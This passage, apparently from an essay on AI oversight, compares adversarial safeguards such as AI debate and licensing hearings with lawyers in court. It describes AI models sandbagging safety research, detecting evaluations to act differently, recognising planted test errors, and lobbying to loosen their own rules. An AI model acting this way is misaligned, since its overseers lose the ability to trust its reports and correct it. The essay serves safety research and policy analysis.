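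Brown-Cohen and colleagues' guarantee also depends on this kind of access. The proof constructs Bob's strategy by letting it query Alice's as often as needed. A developer can easily provide that access when it trains one model to play both roles, but a company in a lawsuit would be very unlikely to let its opponent send unlimited queries to the system preparing its case.

### More work on both sides

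Suppose both sides get the same AI and become ten times as productive. In the ratio form, multiplying both sides' effort by ten leaves the odds unchanged. But neither side can safely cut back, because its odds would then fall. Curl and colleagues expect the same effect in lawsuits, where AI would make each document cheaper to produce but winning would take more documents.

Curl and colleagues' precedent is discovery, the stage of a US lawsuit at which each side must hand over relevant documents. Computers made documents much easier to search, which could have lowered the cost, but there were also far more documents, and lawyers could ask for too many or bury the useful ones among thousands of others. One association of defense lawyers estimated that the parties handed over more than 1,000 pages for every page shown at trial. Among the 200 largest US companies, average spending on big cases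 rose from $66 million in 2000 to $115 million in 2008. Curl and colleagues concede that the evidence on discovery is thin, and these figures don't isolate how much of the increase came from digital documents.

If the extra work by each side's AI turns up evidence that a human lawyer would have missed, the court may decide more cases correctly even though neither side wins more often. For an adversarial safeguard, that would justify a great deal of extra expense. But lawyers can also win by making a case too expensive for the other side to continue, and the side that pays more to keep going tends to settle on worse terms. Even when both sides have the same model, one may have more money to run it.

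The same judge also has to review the extra work. If the second AI in the regulator's hearing answers the 400-page analysis with 400 pages of its own, an officer who could follow 50 pages now has 800 to read. Curl and colleagues cite legal scholar Yonathan Arbel's rough prediction that AI will increase the volume of litigation two- to fivefold. Judges could take longer, delegate more to assistants, or use AI themselves. If they use AI, the outcome depends on whether it is harder to mislead than they are.

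The opponent helps with this problem only if it shortens the judge's task. In the debates that Irving and colleagues imagined, the two sides narrow the argument to one disputed point. Lawyers usually have no incentive to do this, since they can win on any of several grounds and lose little by raising them all. A regulator could copy the debate format by having the opposing AI name its most serious objection and limiting the hearing to that.

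### Will the opposing AI try its hardest?

A tenant whose lawyer does not try can lose their home, and the lawyer may face a malpractice complaint. An AI debater tries because its training rewards winning, and that incentive can be strong. In some versions of their experiment, Kenton and colleagues told the critic to confirm correct answers and attack only real flaws. Early in training it often conceded, but by the end it rarely did, because conceding earned it less reward. Training also largely overrode an instruction to give wrong answers, and the model went back to solving the problems. They did not test whether training could override a goal the model had acquired for itself, which is much harder to override than an instruction.

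The incentive could also weaken over time. Irving and colleagues worried that two debaters might both become honest and lose the ability to expose lies for lack of practice, so that the first to start lying again would win. Kenton and colleagues looked for such cycles by matching earlier versions of each role against later ones and saw no clear sign of them.

Outside training, nothing automatically rewards the opponent for finding an error, and its effort may depend on how it assesses the task. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its GPT-6 Astra model completed about 10 percent of the graded items in coding tasks framed as safety research and about 16 percent in matching tasks framed as capabilities research (*GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*; passage quoted by thezvi).

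It is hard to detect when an opposing AI has not searched thoroughly, because its report looks the same as one from a careful search that found nothing. If both AIs are copies of one model, they may also share blind spots, so the opponent could miss an error even in a careful search. A regulator could plant known errors in some of the developer's documents and count how many the opposing AI reports. That would expose general carelessness, but a system able to recognize the planted errors could report only those and omit a real one.

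## Where does the comparison between a lawyer and an advanced AI fail?

The comparison fails in two ways. Lawyers owe duties to the court, can argue only so many cases, and leave the decision to somebody else. None of this has to be true of an advanced AI system, so the court studies understate how much a safeguard would face. They also understate what the overseer can do. The weaker parties in those studies mostly had to accept the court's procedure as they found it, whereas a government overseeing AI can write the procedure, decide who has to prove what, and test the system before relying on it.

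### Duties to the court

The lawyers in the court studies worked under rules against deceiving the judge. The Nebraska Judicial Branch's *§ 3-503.3. Candor toward the tribunal*, a typical example, forbids lawyers from knowingly making false statements or offering false evidence. A lawyer who learns that a client's evidence was false must correct it, if necessary by telling the court. A lawyer must also disclose controlling authority that directly hurts the client's case if the other side has missed it. Strong lawyers therefore do a little of a weak opponent's work, which presumably makes the measured gaps smaller than differences in skill alone would produce.

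Some lawyers break these rules without being punished. *After the Complaint*, from the Harvard Law School Center on the Legal Profession, reports that Massachusetts processed 3,773 complaints about lawyers in 2025 and referred about 5 percent for formal investigation. Many complaints come from clients who misunderstood the process, so these figures don't show how much dishonesty goes unpunished. But a lawyer who is caught can lose their livelihood. In November 2026 the Ohio Supreme Court indefinitely suspended a lawyer, partly for repeatedly citing cases that an AI system had invented (Connolly 2026, *Ohio Lawyer Suspended Amid Fake AI Cites, Unpaid $647K*).

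An AI system has no license to lose, so the penalty falls on the person who files its work. The Los Angeles Times' *O.C. immigration attorneys suspended for filing briefs filled with AI-hallucinated errors* (2026) describes two lawyers whom a federal appeals court suspended for six months and fined $2,500 each. The court wrote that its rules apply "with equal force" no matter how lawyers prepare their papers. The two lawyers' clients had already won, and the discipline did not change that result.

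Holding the signer responsible works fairly well for invented cases, because anyone can look up a citation. By early May 2026, Charlotin's online database contained 1,398 decisions about invented cases. Signer responsibility works less well for subtle falsehoods, because the Nebraska rule covers only what the lawyer knows to be false. A lawyer who cannot find the error in a 400-page safety analysis can submit the analysis in good faith.

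Kolt doubts that penalties for the AI system itself would fill this gap. Developers may not want to build in penalties that lose them business, a very capable system may be impossible to disable, and its motives may differ so much from a person's that the threat of a penalty has no effect. He considers an alternative from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, in which those subject to the law treat it as a standard for their own conduct, whether or not anyone would punish them. A system like that could be more candid than most lawyers. Kolt considers it an open question whether anyone can build one, partly because it would be hard to distinguish from a system that had only learned to look law-abiding.

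### Influence outside the hearing

By the time a study records a lawyer's win or loss, a dispute has arisen and most of the evidence exists. Lawyers have some influence over whether disputes arise and what evidence exists, but an AI system could have much more. Kolt writes that AI agents can be subjects, users and makers of law. In his example, a startup's agents are in practice subject to the law when they scrape a website, and they use the law when they sign a contract for market data. Similar agents could make law if a government had them draft its rules.

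Cheap legal work changes which disputes reach a judge. In *Hyperlaw*, Thompson (2026) argues that AI will prevent some disputes by helping people write more complete contracts, but will also reduce the incentive to settle by making trials cheaper. Suppose a buyer sues for $10,000 and thinks she has a 60 percent chance of winning, while the seller thinks her chance is 50 percent. If a trial costs each of them $3,000, the buyer should accept anything above $3,000 and the seller should pay up to $8,000, so they can easily settle. If AI cuts the cost to $300 each, the buyer wants at least $5,700 and the seller will pay at most $5,300, so they go to trial.

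Thompson expects precedent to change faster as a result, especially in areas such as accident law, where the parties usually have no contract. A party with a very capable AI system could then bring many cases and pursue the ones most likely to change the law in its favor, as Galanter's repeat players do. The party would benefit even if its win rate were no higher than a good lawyer's. Courts could respond by raising filing fees or restricting who may sue, but this would also keep out some people with good claims.

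AI can also create false evidence. In a California case, plaintiffs without a lawyer repeatedly submitted a video of someone reciting an unavailable witness's words as if it were real testimony, and the judge dismissed the case as a sanction. Saxena (2026), in *U.S. Courts Navigate Internal AI Adoption as Caseloads Surge*, reports this example from Erica Yew, who also described parties falsely claiming that genuine evidence is a deepfake. The court recognized that the video was fake, but Yew expects people to become unreliable at spotting fakes as the technology improves.

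Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) found in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* that trained models can rediscover known gaps in regulations. This ability could also help regulators audit their rules.

An AI system that helps write the rules may not need to look for gaps in them. Kolt notes that a Brazilian city used AI to draft legislation in 2023, and that Anthropic credits several Claude models as contributors to the document that guides Claude's behavior. In both cases, people invited the models to help. Kolt worries that an AI system with influence over the rules that apply to it could make them more lenient. This is not entirely new, since organizations have long lobbied for favorable rules. But the court studies hold the rules fixed and measure only who wins under them, so they make safeguards look more effective than they would be against an adversary that can also influence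 the rules.

### Copies and slow institutions

A win rate also doesn't show how often an advocate can use the same misleading argument. Suppose such an argument wrongly wins one hearing in 100, and the courts take a year to recognize it. A lawyer with 100 hearings that year would win one this way, while an AI system running as thousands of copies might conduct 100,000 and win 1,000. The court studies measure the success rate per case, which is the same for both, but the AI system would do far more damage before anyone corrected the problem.

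Courts can be slow to respond even when they know about a problem. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that US judicial officials were close to shelving their main effort to write AI rules, partly because they could not agree on how to define AI. Cohen-Sasson expects courts to adopt AI more slowly than the people who file cases do, because of purchasing requirements, ethics standards and doubts about reliability.

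Copying also has a disadvantage for the AI's side, because the copies are likely to share the same weaknesses. If one judge discovers how a system misleads people, every other judge can watch for it, whereas a court that exposes one dishonest lawyer learns almost nothing about the next. But the discovery helps only if judges share it and the developer does not change the system first.

### When AI drafts for the judge

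In May 2026 the Georgia Supreme Court threw out an order that a prosecutor had largely written. Hannah Payne, who was serving a life sentence for murder, had asked for a new trial. The prosecutor used AI to draft the state's briefs and a proposed order denying her request, and the trial judge issued an order citing cases that did not exist. The Supreme Court suspended the prosecutor from appearing before it for six months and told the trial judge to issue a new order that neither side's lawyers had prepared. It also complained that the fake citations had sidetracked it from deciding Payne's appeal (opinion in *Hannah Renee Payne v. The State*, FindLaw).

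Judges let lawyers draft orders long before AI, so the older court studies probably include some cases where this happened. Judges' own use of AI is newer. *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026) surveyed a random sample of 502 US federal judges. Of the 112 who replied, more than 60 percent had used AI in their judicial work, and about 22 percent used it weekly or daily. Most of the sample did not reply, so the figures for all judges could be quite different.

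Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge and one of the survey's authors, has AI prepare a timeline of each case and sometimes suggest questions or find weaknesses in the plaintiff's argument. He told Wu, in *Judges are increasingly using AI to draft rulings and prepare for hearings*, that he sometimes has it draft a ruling after he has made his decision. A timeline can affect that decision, because it draws the judge's attention to some events and leaves out others.

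A good independent AI tool could help a judge understand more of a difficult case, in which case the evidence from human courts would be too pessimistic. But Kolt expects a handful of underlying models to power most legal AI. If a party and the judge use the same model, the party can privately test different versions of its argument and submit the one the model rates highest. The court studies include nothing similar, so they understate the risk to a judge who relies on a shared model.

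### What an institution can control

In most of the representation studies, the unrepresented side is an individual facing an institution, such as a tenant against a property company. In AI oversight, the institution may be the weaker side. But a regulator facing a more skilled AI system would still have the advantages of position that Galanter thought mattered more than skill. If he was right, the regulator would do considerably better than an unrepresented tenant.

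A regulator's position has several strengths:

- It can set up a specialized tribunal and limit how the parties use AI there.
- It can ban an activity unless it has approved it, and require monitoring. This leaves less room for clever compliance than a list of prohibited acts.
- A rich government can afford more expertise than almost any company, and it may be able to reserve the strongest models for itself.
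- It can spend months testing draft rules with those models before publishing them, and amend the rules later.
- It might use AI to predict how judges would apply a broad standard, so that honest companies would know what the standard requires.

Private companies have advantages too. They can adopt new AI systems much faster than a government can, and lawmaking is slow by design. They can study the published rules while keeping their own work private. The legal system is also enormous, and some old rules survive mainly because the lawyers' fees for challenging them used to be too high. A developer may need to win only one dispute, because permission to run a better system would also give it a better advocate for the next one.

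Regulators probably have the stronger position within a small area they design carefully, such as licensing the most capable AI systems, but their position is much weaker across the whole legal system, which they cannot redesign all at once. A company that lost before a specialized tribunal might also challenge the decision in the ordinary courts, where fewer of these protections would apply.

### Testing an advocate before relying on it

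An agency can give an AI system the same task again with no memory of the first attempt, whereas a court can't erase a lawyer's memory and repeat a trial. The agency could give the system thousands of old safety files with known problems and count how often it hides one. It could also have the system assess the same product twice, once for the developer and once for a buyer looking for defects, and see what the first assessment omitted.

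Repeated testing can put an upper limit on an AI system's failure rate. If a system has no failures in *n* independent tests, its true failure rate is below about 3/*n* with 95 percent confidence. After 3,000 tests without a failure, the limit is 0.1 percent. No one could learn nearly that much about a lawyer, but a system that failed at that rate would still deceive someone about 100 times in 100,000 hearings.

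The calculation also assumes that the system behaves the same way in real hearings as in tests. Kolt points out that AI agents can often detect an evaluation and act differently during it. A system that lied only in hearings it could reliably identify as real could pass any number of tests. An agency can make tests harder to recognize by using real files and mixing the tests with ordinary work, but it would struggle to prove that this had worked.

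An agency could also read the system's working notes, whereas a human lawyer can usually keep their own confidential. Researchers can also partly examine what happens inside a model, though Kolt expects this to be difficult with superhuman systems. He quotes Alan Turing's remark that the teacher of a learning machine will often be "very largely ignorant" of what is going on inside it.

Testing could also help enforce a stricter duty of candor. When a lawyer appears before a judge unopposed, for example to request an emergency order, the Nebraska rule requires the lawyer to disclose all important facts, including those that hurt the client's case. An agency that cannot match a developer's AI system could treat the hearing as unopposed and demand the same disclosure from the system. It could then check whether the system complies by giving it files with known problems.

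### Who has to prove what at a licensing hearing

Suppose a developer needs a license to deploy a new AI system and has the system argue for the license. Several proposals would put the burden of proof on the developer. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) describes an approval system in which companies must show that a model is safe before they can market it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that regulators might eventually approve the largest training runs in advance. In US nuclear regulation, the applicant already normally has the burden of proof under the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rule *§ 2.325 Burden of proof*.

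The developer would submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) requires the case to be "comprehensible" as well as compelling and valid. A hearing officer who applied this requirement could reject an argument because it was impossible to follow.

A standard example from economics shows what superior advocacy could achieve. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) describes a prosecutor who wants a conviction and chooses what kind of investigation to run, and a judge who initially thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the defendant is guilty. Suppose instead that 30 of every 100 AI systems submitted for a license are safe, and that the licensing officer knows this but cannot tell which ones. If the officer licenses any system that is at least 50 percent likely to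 be safe, the developers' best strategy is a test that all 30 safe systems and 30 of the 70 unsafe ones pass. Any system that passes is then exactly 50 percent likely to be safe, so the officer licenses all 60. Half of the licensed systems are unsafe, even though the officer understands the test perfectly and makes no mistake in reasoning.

If *p* is the share of systems that are safe and *t* is the confidence the officer requires, then

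share licensed ≤ *p* / *t*,

because at least a share *t* of the licensed systems has to be safe, and only a share *p* of all systems is. This is a true ceiling as long as the officer's confidence is accurate. A test that perfectly separated safe systems from unsafe ones would lead to 30 licenses, so anything above 30 is what the developers gain from controlling the evidence.

| Rule | Result without any evidence | Most licenses possible, per 100 systems | Unsafe systems among them |
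|---|---|---|---|
| Developer must show safety with 95% confidence | Refused | 31.6 | 1.6 |
| Developer must show that safety is at least 50% likely | Refused | 60 | 30 |
| Agency must show danger with 95% confidence | Granted | 100 | 70 |

Under the last rule, the officer starts out 70 percent sure that each system is dangerous, which is not enough to refuse a license. The developers win every case if they can prevent the agency from producing convincing evidence. Moving the burden of proof to the agency while keeping the same demanding standard raises the most developers can gain from 1.6 licenses to 70. If both sides only had to meet a 50 percent standard, moving the burden would change the outcome only in exact ties. Regulators therefore need to choose the standard of proof as carefully as they choose who bears the burden.

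The ceiling also depends on how many systems are safe. If 90 of every 100 were safe, developers could get licenses for almost 95 even under the strictest rule, including nearly half of the ten unsafe ones. There is also a serious possibility that an AI system could make the officer 95 percent confident with evidence that justified only 60 percent, because people readily trust what they cannot follow. In that case, the ceiling in the original example would rise from 31.6 licenses to 50, including 20 for unsafe systems.

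The developers' advantage comes from designing the tests. An agency can reduce it by designing the tests itself, and should do so even if the developer's AI system would design them better. Eloquence alone would not help the developers under the first two rules. In the courtroom version, *Commitment and Randomization in Communication* (2024) shows that a judge ignores a prosecutor who can only make claims, and always acquits.

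Putting the burden of proof on the developer may also not help an opponent who never gets a hearing. In one type of nuclear case, the applicant has the ultimate burden of proof, but whoever asks for a full hearing must show that one is needed, according to FindLaw's *§ 10.2.1117 Burden of proof*. An outside group could lose to a superior AI system at that first step, before the developer had to prove anything.

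*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) recommends stopping development if nobody can make a convincing safety case, but concedes that a watertight case for a very advanced model may be impossible before training. Developers would have a strong reason to get such a strict standard changed. In the example, lowering the standard from 95 to 50 percent would raise the maximum number of licenses they could win from about 32 to 60, a far bigger gain than any argument at the hearing could bring. A developer might therefore benefit more from using its AI system to lobby the people who write the rules than to argue before the officer.
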